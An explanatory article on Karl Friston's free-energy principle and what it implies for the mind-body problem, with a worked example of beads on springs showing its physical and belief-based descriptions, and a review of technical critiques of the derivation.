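# The free-energy principle and the mind-body problem: physicalism, dual-aspect monism and dualism

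## What are the free-energy principle and the main positions on mind and body?

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of systems that persist. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. The principle applies to cells, brains and animals, and in its widest version to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. In this account, the inside of such a system behaves as if it held probabilistic beliefs about the outside and kept revising them. The same process can therefore be described in physical terms or in terms that sound mental. Friston and several philosophers and psychologists have used these two descriptions to argue about how mind relates to matter, and they have reached different conclusions.

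### The mind-body problem

The mind-body problem is the problem of how people's physical features, such as weight, shape and location, relate to their mental features, such as pains, beliefs and wishes. Crane (2025), in *The Mind-Body Problem*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, divides it into the questions of how a decision can move an arm if the mind is not physical, and why any mental state feels like anything if the mind is physical. A good answer to one question tends to make the other harder to answer.

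The philosopher David Chalmers named the second question the hard problem of consciousness. He contrasts it with problems he calls easy, such as how the brain tells colours apart or stores a memory. The easy problems may take decades to solve, but everyone knows what a solution would look like: a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why experience accompanies these functions, and it remains even after every mechanism has been explained. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, quotes Chalmers's wording: "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks the free-energy principle can answer this question.

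### The positions

Substance dualism is René Descartes's view that mind and body are two distinct kinds of thing, each able to exist on its own. He held that the whole nature of a mind is to think and the whole nature of a body is to take up space. In 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia, who had read his *Meditations*, wrote to ask him how such a mind could start a voluntary movement. She reasoned that one thing moves another by pushing it or through the shape and qualities of its surface. Pushing requires contact and a surface requires extension, and Descartes's soul is capable of neither. In a later letter, she added that she could more easily grant the soul matter and extension than grant an immaterial thing the power to move a body. Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, argues that her real target was Descartes's definition of the soul as a thing that only thinks, and that she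 still held soul and body to be separate substances. The interaction problem is still raised against dualism, but it no longer depends on the idea that movement requires pushing. Its modern form starts from the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, which seems to leave no physical event for a separate mind to cause.

Property dualists hold that there is only one kind of substance, but that some things made of it have irreducible mental properties as well as physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes this view from the weaker claim that mental vocabulary cannot be translated into physical vocabulary. No phrase of physics or chemistry is equivalent to the word "hurricane", yet each hurricane is nothing more than air and water in motion. So a theory that offers two descriptions of one system does not thereby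 show that the system has two kinds of property, even if neither description can be translated into the other. A property dualist makes the stronger claim that a complete physical inventory of a brain in pain would leave something out. The difficulty for this view is that the physical properties seem to account for all the behaviour by themselves, which would mean that the felt pain is not what makes anyone cry out.

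Physicalism is the view that everything mental is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, so two creatures could not differ mentally without also differing physically. Identity theorists say that a mental state is a brain state, just as the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. A persistent objection is that animals with very different nervous systems may well share the same mental state. Functionalists avoid this objection by defining a mental state by its role. For them, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance, whatever it is made of. But the hard problem then remains in full, because something could apparently fill that role without feeling anything.

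Physicalists also differ over how much they expect to explain. Crane points out that mental states could be identical with physical ones even if nobody could ever explain psychology in terms of physics. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, favour the more ambitious view that physical properties explain mental ones, which they call reductive materialism.

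Dual-aspect monists hold that mind and matter are two aspects of one reality and that neither reduces to the other. The view goes back to Baruch Spinoza in the seventeenth century, who recognised a single substance, God, with thought and extension among its attributes. He treats a circle in nature and the idea of that circle as one thing conceived in two ways, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*. Solms holds a present-day version. When he wakes, he finds that he exists, and when he looks in the mirror, he finds that his body exists. He takes these to be the same thing observed from two points of view. He compares asking how the brain produces the mind to asking how lightning causes thunder, when electricity underlies both. The difficulty, as Solms recognises, is saying what underlies mind and brain in the same way. If it is a thing with two irreducible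 kinds of property, the position becomes property dualism.

Neutral monism is a closely related view. In its classic versions, the basic ingredients of the world are neither mental nor physical, and both minds and bodies are arrangements of them. The physicist Ernst Mach gave the example of a colour, which is a physical object when one studies how it depends on the lamp and a sensation when one studies how it depends on the retina. William James and Bertrand Russell developed the idea further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005), a convincingly neutral ingredient has proved hard to name. Mach proposed "sensations" and James "pure experience", but critics have long suspected that both are mental.

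Panpsychists place mentality among the fundamental features of the world and find it everywhere in nature, so they have to explain how many tiny minds add up to one large one. Panprotopsychists make the more cautious claim that the basic constituents of the world are not conscious but have special properties that together make up consciousness when enough of them are arranged in the right way. This leaves a different explanatory gap. Closer to Truth, a television series whose website catalogues theories of consciousness, describes the gap for one version of the view as the problem of how qualities that nobody experiences come to be experienced.

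Professional philosophers disagree about which of these positions is correct. In a 2020 survey, 51 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 22 per cent dualism and 8 per cent panpsychism.

### The free-energy principle

The inside of a bacterium in a pond stays different from the water around it, even though food, heat and poisons constantly cross its membrane. Of all the states its molecules could be in, the bacterium keeps to a small set and returns to that set after a disturbance. Friston starts from the idea that anything that persists has characteristic states like these. Other states are improbable for a thing of its kind, and surprisal measures how improbable a state is. A thing that persists therefore keeps its surprisal low, at least on average.

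The other ingredient is a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. It consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Given the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. Because the two affect each other only through the blanket, an observer can treat the internal states as encoding estimates of what lies outside. Variational free energy evaluates those estimates against the sensory states. It is never lower than surprisal, so keeping it low also keeps surprisal low. It is different from thermodynamic free energy, which is energy available to do work.

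The free-energy principle is the claim that any system that persists and is separable from its surroundings behaves as if it minimised variational free energy. The words "as if" are part of the claim, and much of the later argument depends on them.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the principle to a paper on the cerebral cortex that Friston published in 2005. At first it concerned the brain, which on this account is, or contains, a statistical model of its world. Perception and learning make the brain more like the world, while action makes the world more like the brain's model of it. Friston extended the principle to biological self-organisation in general in *Life as we know it* (2013), and then to any "thing" with a Markov blanket, including rocks and societies, in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). Researchers have since applied the mathematics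 to the immune system, the growth of bodily form and the spread of information through social networks.

The direction of explanation changed as the principle's scope widened. Friston describes this change in an interview with the writer Tony Sobrado, *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston and Sobrado, 2026). If a bacterium exists and keeps to its characteristic states, then its behaviour must take the form of minimising free energy. It does not minimise free energy in order to survive. Friston compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Experiments cannot refute such a principle, but they can test particular models built with it.

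In this respect the principle differs from two ideas often mentioned with it. Predictive processing is a hypothesis that brains constantly predict their own sensory input and use the errors to correct the predictions. It could be false of brains, and it doesn't apply to rocks. Active inference is an approach to modelling agents that builds on the principle. The modelled agent revises its beliefs to fit what it senses, and also acts to make what it senses fit its predictions. Even specialists use the three names interchangeably, as one of Friston's co-authors does in Asterisk's *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*. The difference matters for the mind-body question because experimental support for predictive processing in the cortex is not automatically support for a claim about everything that has a boundary.

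### Two words in special senses

A "belief" in this literature is a probability distribution over external states, encoded by internal states. It need not be conscious, and its owner need not be able to put it into words. A bacterium has a belief about sugar, in this sense, if its internal chemistry corresponds to a probability distribution over how much sugar is outside. This doesn't tell us whether the bacterium believes anything in the way a person believes that it will rain. Friston and colleagues give the example of a lectern, which one can describe as convinced that doing nothing is the best way to last, even though it has no convictions.

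"Sentience" is the more misleading of the two words. Philosophers normally use it to mean the capacity to feel. The 2020 paper with the word in its title uses it to mean only being "responsive to sensory impressions", so any system with sensory states that affect its internal states counts as sentient. The paper's "physics of sentience" is therefore not a physics of feeling, although it is meant to help explain where consciousness comes from.

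### Why the metaphysical question arises

Friston regards the free-energy principle as a tool for narrowing down questions about consciousness. He told Sobrado that it is not a theory of consciousness and, strictly speaking, not a theory at all. *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle* (Wiese and Friston, 2021) presents it as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist, which is different from what it is to have experience.

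The second description raises the mind-body problem. When someone describes a bacterium's chemistry as the updating of beliefs, this could be a fact about the bacterium or just a convenient way to describe it. If it is a fact, then even very simple systems have something at least faintly mind-like, which is relevant to neutral monism and panprotopsychism. If it is just convenient, then a human brain, which gets the same kind of description, must have something more that makes its beliefs real, and physicalists need to explain what that is. Even for the brain, it remains a question whether the two descriptions refer to one set of properties or two.

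The equations of the free-energy principle are the same whichever position one takes on mind and body. Friston and colleagues concede this. They argue that physicalism is the most plausible interpretation but admit that they cannot conclusively rule out the others. Crane similarly thinks that predictive processing fits reductive physicalism and property dualism equally well.

The debate over these questions is recent, and its main steps are few:

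- In 2018 Solms and Friston connected consciousness with free energy by way of arousal, an argument that Solms expanded the following year with feeling at its centre.
- In April 2020 Friston, the philosopher Wanja Wiese and the psychiatrist Allan Hobson proposed Markovian monism, the view that there is one kind of thing and one kind of irreducible property, and that having a Markov blanket is part of what gives a system any mental properties it has.
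- Also in 2020, the philosopher Alex Kiefer explored a form of identity theory on which the brain's thermodynamic free energy directly encodes its variational free energy.
- In 2021 the critics replied, among them Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *The Free Energy Principle*, whose subtitle grants the principle "good science" and charges it with "questionable philosophy", and Mel Andrews, who warned against mistaking the mathematics for the territory.
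- In June 2026 Sobrado pressed Friston to say whether the brain causes experience or is identical with it, and Friston, remarking that he was being made to choose, said that experience is identical to the brain's physical activity.

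## How does the principle give one system two descriptions?

Both descriptions come from a single derivation, which starts from ordinary statistical physics and uses no mental-sounding terms until about halfway through. Friston and colleagues present it in their 2020 paper, taking most of the proofs from Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019).

The steps are easier to follow in a small system, such as three beads in a row between two walls. Four identical springs join the beads to each other and the end beads to the walls. The beads sit in a thick, warm fluid whose molecules jostle them. Each bead's state is one number, its displacement from its resting place. The left bead represents the outside world, the middle bead the boundary, and the right bead the inside of the system.

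### The four kinds of state

Let x stand for the state of everything under study, written as a list of numbers. Friston and colleagues sort these numbers into four groups:

- η (the Greek letter eta) stands for the external states, such as the amount of sugar in the water around a bacterium.
- s stands for the sensory states, which in a bacterium are the states of the cell surface.
- a stands for the active states, which in a bacterium are the states of the actin filaments, protein fibres that lie under the surface and can push it outwards.
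- μ (mu) stands for the internal states, here the chemistry inside the cell.

The sensory and active states make up the Markov blanket, b. The blanket and the internal states together are the "particular" states, meaning the states of the particle, or thing, itself.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" for use with networks of statistical dependence. The defining condition is

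p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

where p is a probability and the upright bar means "given". The condition does not mean that inside and outside are unrelated. When the left-hand bead swings to the right it pushes the middle bead, which pushes the right-hand bead, so the two end beads tend to lean the same way. Their correlation is one third. But a person who can already see the middle bead learns nothing more about the left-hand one by looking at the right-hand one.

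The beads' displacements follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. In a suitable unit of length, this table, the precision matrix, specifies the distribution completely:

| | External η | Blanket b | Internal μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| External η | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Blanket b | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Internal μ | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A precision matrix is the inverse of the table of variances and covariances. Each −1 corresponds to a spring between neighbouring beads, and the zeros reflect the absence of a spring between the two end beads. These zeros express the Markov blanket condition. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Gaussian system meets this condition exactly when the precision matrix entries linking external and internal states are zero. The paper's example uses almost the same matrix, but with +1 in place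 of −1. Inverting the table above gives a variance of 3/4 for each end bead, a variance of 1 for the middle bead and a covariance of 1/4 between the two ends.

Friston and colleagues also describe the blanket in terms of influence. Internal and external states affect each other only through the blanket, internal states do not influence sensory states, and external states do not influence active states. This requirement differs from the statistical one. Da Costa and colleagues give a system of three states that meets the statistical condition even though its internal and external states influence each other directly. In the row of beads, the middle bead's neighbours do not push each other directly. But the middle bead is the only blanket state and both neighbours push it, so it acts as both a sensory and an active state.

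### The physical description

Physicists describe motion of this jostled kind with the Langevin equation:

dx/dτ = f(x) + ω

The left side is the rate at which the state x changes with time, τ (tau). The flow, f(x), is the part of the change determined by the present state alone, and ω (omega) is a random fluctuation. In the bead example, f(x) comes from the pull of the springs and ω from molecules hitting the beads. The amplitude of the fluctuations, Γ (capital gamma), is half their variance.

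Friston and colleagues then assume that the system has characteristic states. However it starts, after long enough there is a settled probability p(x) of finding it in any given state, and this probability no longer changes. This is the steady state. The surprisal of a state is

I(x) = −ln p(x)

Surprisal is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9 nats.

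Random kicks by themselves would spread the beads over an ever wider range of positions. If the probabilities nevertheless stay constant, the flow must undo the spreading. The Fokker-Planck equation, which tracks how a probability distribution changes over time, shows what sort of flow can do this. If the rate of change of the distribution is zero, then

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇I(x)

Here ∇I(x) is the gradient of surprisal, which points in the direction of fastest increase and is larger where the increase is steeper. The −Γ part of the flow runs down this slope towards more probable states. It is stronger where the fluctuations are stronger, and it exactly cancels the spreading they cause. The Q part runs along contours of equal surprisal. It stays on these contours because Q is antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses every sign.

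The sideways flow makes the steady state a non-equilibrium one. The flow neither raises nor lowers the entropy of the steady state, but it gives the process a clear direction in time, as *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) explains. Only the heat of the fluid drives the beads, so their sideways flow, Q, is zero and they settle into ordinary thermal equilibrium, the simplest case that the equation covers. A living cell, which burns fuel to stay as it is, would need the Q term. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) adds a correction term for systems in which Q differs from state to state.

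Since p(x) describes which states the system tends to be in, a flow towards low surprisal means only that the system moves back towards those states.

The blanket now simplifies the equation for two of the four groups of states. External states do not influence the internal or the active states, so the flow of these two groups depends only on the particular states:

flow of a and μ = (Q − Γ) ∇I(s, a, μ)

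where the gradient concerns changes in a and μ alone. Friston and colleagues call these two groups the autonomous states. In their interpretation, changes in internal states correspond to perception and changes in active states to action, and both run down the same slope.

For the right-hand bead, with Γ set to 1, the equation becomes

dμ/dτ = b − 2μ + ω

The left-hand bead does not appear in it. Suppose someone holds the middle bead at a displacement of 2. If the right-hand bead is at 0, the springs pull it to the right at a rate of 2. If it is at 2, they pull it to the left at the same rate. At 1, halfway between its neighbour's displacement and the wall's, the two pulls cancel. This is a complete physical description of how the bead moves, and it includes only positions, springs and kicks.

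### From internal states to beliefs

For any given state of the blanket, the internal state has some average value. For the same state of the blanket, the external states have some probability distribution. Friston and colleagues pair the two. Someone who knew the average internal state, and who had a list of the pairs, could look up how probable each external state is. In symbols,

q(η; μ) = p(η | b), when μ is the average internal state given b

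The left side, q(η; μ), is the Bayesian belief that the internal state μ encodes. The right side is the posterior, the distribution an ideal statistician would reach after seeing only the blanket.

When the middle bead is at 2, the left-hand and right-hand beads both have an average displacement of 1, and the left-hand bead's variance is 1/2. So a right-hand bead at 1 encodes the belief that the left-hand bead is at about 1, give or take 0.7. When the middle bead is at −1, the right-hand bead averages −0.5, and the belief's mean is also −0.5. The variance is 1/2 in both cases because, in a Gaussian system, the blanket's position changes the expected external state but not the uncertainty about it.

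"Encodes" means only that such a correspondence exists. The derivation does not require anything inside the system to consult the list of pairs, but it does require more than a blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) points out that a smooth map must also link the expected internal states to the expected external ones. How many real systems have such a map is a separate question.

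The pairing concerns averages, but a real internal state fluctuates. Da Costa and colleagues therefore extend it so that every internal state encodes a belief. They define a function σ (sigma) that converts an internal state μ into the matching external state. The encoded belief has mean σ(μ) and the same variance as the posterior. For the beads, σ(μ) is μ because the row is symmetrical. In one of their examples, the internal states are patterns of activity in the visual cortex and the external states are the scenes in front of the eyes, so σ would convert the patterns into scenes. The encoded belief equals the posterior only when the internal state is at its average. The right-hand bead jitters around 1 with a variance of 1/2, so at most moments the belief it encodes is somewhat wrong.

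A belief of this kind needs a model that relates causes to their effects, and that model is the steady-state distribution, p(η, b, μ). Friston and colleagues call this distribution a generative model when they read it as specifying how external states and particular states occur together. So the system need not contain its model as a separate part. For the beads, the generative model is the precision matrix above, and the springs and the heat of the fluid determine every number in it.

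### Free energy as surprisal plus a divergence

Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, write variational free energy as

F = I(b) + D[q(η; μ) ‖ p(η | b)]

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket state. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of ln q − ln p over all possible external states, with each state weighted by its probability under q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. Free energy equals surprisal when the belief is exactly right.

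With the middle bead at 2, the surprisal of the blanket is about 2.92 nats. If the right-hand bead is at 1, the belief matches the posterior, the divergence is zero and the free energy is also 2.92. If it is at 0, the belief has a mean of 0 when the correct mean is 1. The divergence is then exactly 1, and the free energy rises to 3.92. For a right-hand bead at any position μ, the formula is

F = 2.92 + (μ − 1)²

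The slope of this curve is 2μ − 2. The pull of the springs on the right-hand bead, with the middle bead at 2, is 2 − 2μ, which is the same expression with its sign reversed. The equation of motion can therefore also take this form:

dμ/dτ = −dF/dμ + ω

In the earlier form of the equation, two springs pull a bead towards the point where their forces balance. In this form, the system revises a belief about the left-hand bead to reduce its error. Both forms predict the same movement at every moment, and neither includes a cause that the other lacks. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) presents this equivalence as the core intuition behind the principle.

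The match is exact here because the row is symmetrical. If the springs on the left were stiffer than those on the right, the slope of free energy and the pull of the springs would be proportional rather than equal. Friston and colleagues use an "approximately equal" sign in their general equation.

Free energy is also the sum of complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is the divergence between the belief and the prior, which is the distribution of external states before anyone looks at the blanket. Inaccuracy is how surprising the blanket state would be, on average, if the belief were true. The table gives both for the beads.

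| With the middle bead at 2 | Right-hand bead at 1 | Right-hand bead at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the blanket | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Divergence from the posterior | 0 | 1.00 |
| Free energy | 2.92 | 3.92 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Inaccuracy | 2.22 | 3.88 |

The belief centred on 0 is simpler, because 0 is where the left-hand bead usually is. But it accounts poorly for a middle bead at 2, and it loses more in accuracy than it saves in complexity.

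Internal states can only reduce the divergence. However the right-hand bead moves, free energy cannot fall below 2.92 while the middle bead stays at 2. It can fall further only if the blanket itself changes. If the middle bead moved from 2 to 1, its surprisal would drop from 2.92 to 1.42. In the general theory, active states make this kind of change. They descend the same free-energy gradient as the internal states, but by changing what the system senses.

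The definition of free energy differs between these papers, and the numbers depend on it. Parr and colleagues start from the surprisal of the blanket alone. In the 2020 paper, Friston and colleagues start from the surprisal of all the particular states, which also counts how improbable the internal state is. Da Costa and colleagues also use this wider surprisal, and their formula changes the two values for the beads from 2.92 and 3.92 to 3.49 and 5.49. The ranking of the two internal states stays the same.

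The choice affects how much must be shown to justify the belief description. In the 2019 monograph, Friston calls the wider quantity "particular free energy" and sets the belief equal to the posterior by definition, so the divergence is always zero and free energy is another name for surprisal. He grants that one could see this as a mathematical "sleight of hand". He finds the narrower quantity more interesting in practice because it allows the belief to be wrong and the system to improve it.

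### Two ways to measure one movement

So far, each belief is just an item on a list. To measure how far apart two beliefs are, Friston and colleagues use information geometry, the branch of mathematics that treats probability distributions as points in a space with distances between them.

The divergence D cannot serve as a distance directly, because in general the divergence from one distribution to another differs from the divergence in the opposite direction. This difference disappears over very small steps. So the method is to take a tiny step, see how sharply D curves upwards as the step grows, and add up many such steps along a path. The curvature of D is the Fisher information metric, g. For a small change dμ in the internal state, the distance dℓ satisfies

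dℓ² = g × dμ²

The length of a path is, roughly, the number of distinguishable distributions that one passes on the way.

For Gaussian distributions with a fixed variance, g is one divided by that variance. The beads' beliefs have a variance of 1/2, so g is 2, and each unit a bead moves changes its belief by the square root of 2, or about 1.41 units. When the right-hand bead moves directly from 2 to 0, the belief it encodes therefore travels about 2.83 units. A less confident belief would travel a shorter distance. With a variance of 2, the same movement would cover only about 1.41 units, because broad distributions overlap more and are harder to tell apart.

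This is the extrinsic information geometry. It is extrinsic because the distributions it compares are about something outside the system.

The other geometry concerns the internal states. Imagine many identical rows of beads whose right-hand beads start with an average displacement of 2 and their usual variance of 3/4. Over time the average drifts back to 0 while the variance stays the same. At each moment τ, the right-hand bead's position has a probability distribution, and the same metric can measure how far this distribution moves as the average drifts. Each unit of displacement now counts as a distance of the square root of 4/3, or about 1.15, so the distance from 2 to 0 is about 2.31.

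This is the intrinsic information geometry. Friston and colleagues use time as its coordinate, though they note that thermodynamic variables such as pressure could also serve. The distance grows quickly at first, then levels off as the system settles. In their example, the range of things a person might be doing differs a good deal between now and two minutes from now, but hardly at all between a year from now and a year and two minutes from now.

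| | Intrinsic geometry | Extrinsic geometry |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Distributions of internal states | Beliefs about external states |
| What changes along the path | Time | The internal state |
| Variance for the beads | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Distance when μ goes from 2 to 0 | 2.31 | 2.83 |

One movement thus has two lengths. The intrinsic length belongs to a population of rows (or to the probabilities for one row), while the extrinsic length belongs to a particular position of the right-hand bead, so they describe the same movement only to the extent that the bead follows the population's average.

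Friston and colleagues say that each geometry is reducible to the other, in the sense that the two are necessarily linked. They explain in a footnote that any change in the internal states produces a movement in both spaces, but the spaces remain formally different because one contains parameters of beliefs about external states and the other contains parameters of the probabilities of internal states. Likewise, the figures 2.31 and 2.83 for the beads measure different things, but anyone who has the precision matrix can calculate both, so neither adds information to the matrix.

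The paper describes internal states as having a "dual aspect" information geometry and notes its resemblance to dual-aspect monism. On what it calls a simple interpretation, the intrinsic geometry would belong to matter and the extrinsic geometry to mind.

### From slopes to forces

Surprisal and free energy are in nats, while a physicist who wants to explain why a bead moves will ask for a force, which involves energy in joules. Friston and colleagues make the conversion with two constants. One is the temperature, T. The other is Boltzmann's constant, k, which relates temperature to the energy of molecular motion. They define a thermodynamic potential, U:

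U = kT × I

A force is the downward slope of a potential, so multiplying the gradient of surprisal by kT and reversing its sign gives a force. By the Einstein-Smoluchowski relation, the amplitude of the fluctuations, Γ, equals kT times the mobility, which measures how fast a particle moves through its surroundings for a given push. Substituting both into the equation for the flow and leaving out the sideways part gives mobility times force, the usual rule for a particle in a thick fluid.

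Variational free energy has approximately the same gradients as surprisal, so it gives the same forces. Friston and colleagues can therefore describe the forces that move a system's internal states both as thermodynamic forces and as the pull of evidence on beliefs. They think this makes the appearance of Cartesian duality "pleasingly transparent". They also say clearly that the conversion only assigns units.

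Multiplying the surprisal of the whole row of beads by kT, which is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, gives the energy stored in its springs, apart from a constant. If the middle bead is held at 2 and the right-hand bead moves from 0 to 1, the spring energy falls by exactly kT and the free energy by exactly 1 nat. The fluid absorbs the lost spring energy as heat. Parr and colleagues derive the general version of this result. If the sideways flow is ignored and the system stays close to its most probable state, the heat it gives off is roughly kT times the fall in its variational free energy, so one can calculate the heat released when a belief is corrected.

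This conversion holds at the steady state. In the 2019 monograph, Friston shows that before a collection of particles reaches that state, its thermodynamic potential and its steady-state surprisal are different functions. The mismatch between them corresponds to thermodynamic free energy, which falls as the particles approach the steady state.

Variational and thermodynamic free energy remain different quantities after the change of units, as Friston and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper. Both have the form of an energy minus an entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. But variational free energy uses the entropy of a belief about external states, whereas thermodynamic free energy uses the entropy of the physical states themselves. These entropies can move in opposite directions, since minimising variational free energy makes the belief broader and usually makes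 the internal states less spread out. The change of units is also not enough to establish Alex Kiefer's further proposal that one of the two free energies encodes the other in the brain.

### The derivation does not show that the system has a mind

By the definitions above, the right-hand bead has beliefs about the left-hand bead and revises them using evidence from the middle one. Two springs and some warm fluid cause it to do so. Few people would say that the right-hand bead thinks the left-hand bead is at 1, and the mathematics doesn't require them to.

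After deriving the two geometries, Friston and colleagues ask whether every system with a Markov blanket has a mind, or is conscious. They reply that the "formalism itself does not answer these questions". An extrinsic geometry means that one can map internal states to probability distributions over external states, but it doesn't follow that the resulting description refers to anything that exists in the system. They use the example of a lectern to make this point. They even raise the possibility that the dual geometry has no metaphysical significance.

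They are less consistent about which properties such a system does have. When they introduce the two geometries, they write that these give a system computational properties, including probabilistic beliefs, but not mental states or consciousness. Later in the paper, they set apart systems that merely behave "as if" they carried out computations over beliefs, and those systems would not literally have even the computational properties. The row of beads seems to belong in that group. They say one would have to defend an account of computation before deciding whether a bacterium or a brain belongs there too, and they leave that task outside the paper.

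## Do all bounded systems really have both descriptions?

In 2020 Friston and colleagues wrote that the information geometry of any system with distinguishable internal and external states "must acquire a dual aspect". Markovian monism depends on this being true of every such system. If some systems have a boundary and a physical description but no belief description, then a boundary alone does not give a system anything that could ground a mind. The row of beads has both descriptions, but it is unusually simple and symmetrical. Since 2020 several groups have checked whether the derivation works for systems that are less so.

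### Steps that do not follow

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divided the argument of Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) into six steps and found that three do not follow from its assumptions. Their counterexamples are linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal state.

The 2013 paper defines a Markov blanket by influence, while later papers define it by statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. In one of their examples, every influence that the first definition permits has a strength of −2/3, and internal and external states do not directly influence each other. Yet the precision-matrix entry linking them is about −0.14, and the statistical definition requires it to be exactly zero.

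The other failures remain even in systems that meet both conditions. One step rewrites the motion of the internal and active states as a descent on surprisal and drops several sideways terms that are generally not zero. One can assume these terms are zero, but under the strictest version of that assumption, the four groups of states form a chain from outside to sensory to active to inside, so the sensory states no longer affect the inside directly. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" is still the right word for these states.

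According to the free energy lemma, the central step in the argument, some belief encoded by the internal state always yields a free energy that reproduces the motion. In one counterexample, the active state pushes the external state, and the states don't otherwise influence each other. An observer who sees the active state at 4 should expect the external state to be at 1. Nothing influences the internal state, so its belief cannot depend on where the active state is. The active state decays towards zero at a rate of 1, but if the internal state encodes a belief centred on zero, the free-energy formula gives a rate of 18/17. The error is small, but no choice of belief removes it at every position.

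A further counterexample shows that the free-energy equations can be correct even when the "belief" doesn't track anything. It is, in effect, a row of four beads between two walls. The first bead is outside, the second sensory, the third active and the fourth inside. In suitable units, the best estimate of the first bead's position is half the displacement of the second, with a variance of 1. Suppose the fourth bead always encodes the same belief, that the first bead is at zero. The equations still describe the motion of the third and fourth beads exactly, because the error in this belief depends only on the second bead. The belief is 2 nats away from the posterior when the second bead is at 4, and 50 nats away when it is at 20.

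Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. They said the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which no state is influenced by all the others, and that early papers had not made this explicit. They also specified a form of flow that is sufficient for a blanket, with no sideways coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. This condition excludes the system with the isolated internal state.

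It does not exclude the row of four beads, which has no sideways flow at all. The reply here is that the size of the gap between belief and posterior doesn't matter, because only slopes affect motion and a constant gap leaves them unchanged. Friston and colleagues grant, however, that nothing guarantees the gap is constant. One can instead define the gap as zero, as in the 2019 monograph, but then one cannot say in what form the internal states express the belief. Friston and colleagues conclude that self-organisation "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". This is much weaker than the claim that such systems must have a second aspect, since the reading may always be available because the definitions are flexible.

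The newer papers also change what encodes the belief. In 2013 it was the internal state itself, and now it is the average or most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that this version escapes their counterexamples, but they regard it as a different theory. The average internal state depends on the blanket alone, so in the row of three beads, anyone who sees the middle bead can work out the right-hand bead's average position without looking at that bead. The right-hand bead's actual position is also a poorer guide to the left-hand bead, accounting for one ninth of its variance, while the middle bead's position accounts for one third. It is therefore unclear why the belief should belong to the inside rather than to the boundary. For a view that seeks the basis of mind in a system's internal states, this is a more serious problem than a missing term in an equation.

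Friston and colleagues accept that inference then appears only on average, and compare this to how neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to a stimulus. Their example of a system with both descriptions is a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is external, the mercury's temperature is sensory, its volume is active and the height of the column is internal. One can describe the thermometer as responding to heat or as inferring the air temperature. As with the lectern, then, the second description does not by itself identify anything as mental.

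### How common are suitable systems?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how many systems meet the conditions. They studied linear systems with random noise and weak coupling between states, because these are the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium and they can be solved by hand. They expanded the solution in powers of the coupling strength, so that each further term captures longer chains of influence.

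If one keeps only the first term, every system with the right pattern of influences has a blanket, but the second term usually removes it. A sensory state that affects both inside and outside leaves a trace in each, and these traces remain correlated even when the sensory state's present value is known. Active states have the same effect. The system keeps its blanket only if these contributions happen to cancel, or if it has a special layout such as a one-way loop or a chain with two layers of boundary. With stronger coupling, even these layouts generally lose the blanket unless all the influences are symmetric.

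How much this matters depends on how exact a blanket has to be. If all the permitted influences have a strength of 0.1, the formula gives an unwanted link of about 0.005 between inside and outside, compared with about 0.1 between outside and sensory states. Aguilera and colleagues accept that the blanket is a fair approximation when coupling is very weak. Markovian monists still have to decide whether an approximate blanket is enough. If they require an exact one, few real creatures qualify, but if they accept an approximate one, having a blanket becomes a matter of degree, and so does whatever a blanket contributes to having a mind.

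The condition for free-energy gradients is stricter. Aguilera and colleagues found that the sideways terms between groups vanish only if neighbouring groups influence each other with exactly equal strength. Energy may still drive circulation within a group, but not between the organism and its surroundings. Living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings, for instance across cell membranes whose two faces differ. The researchers conclude that the requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters".

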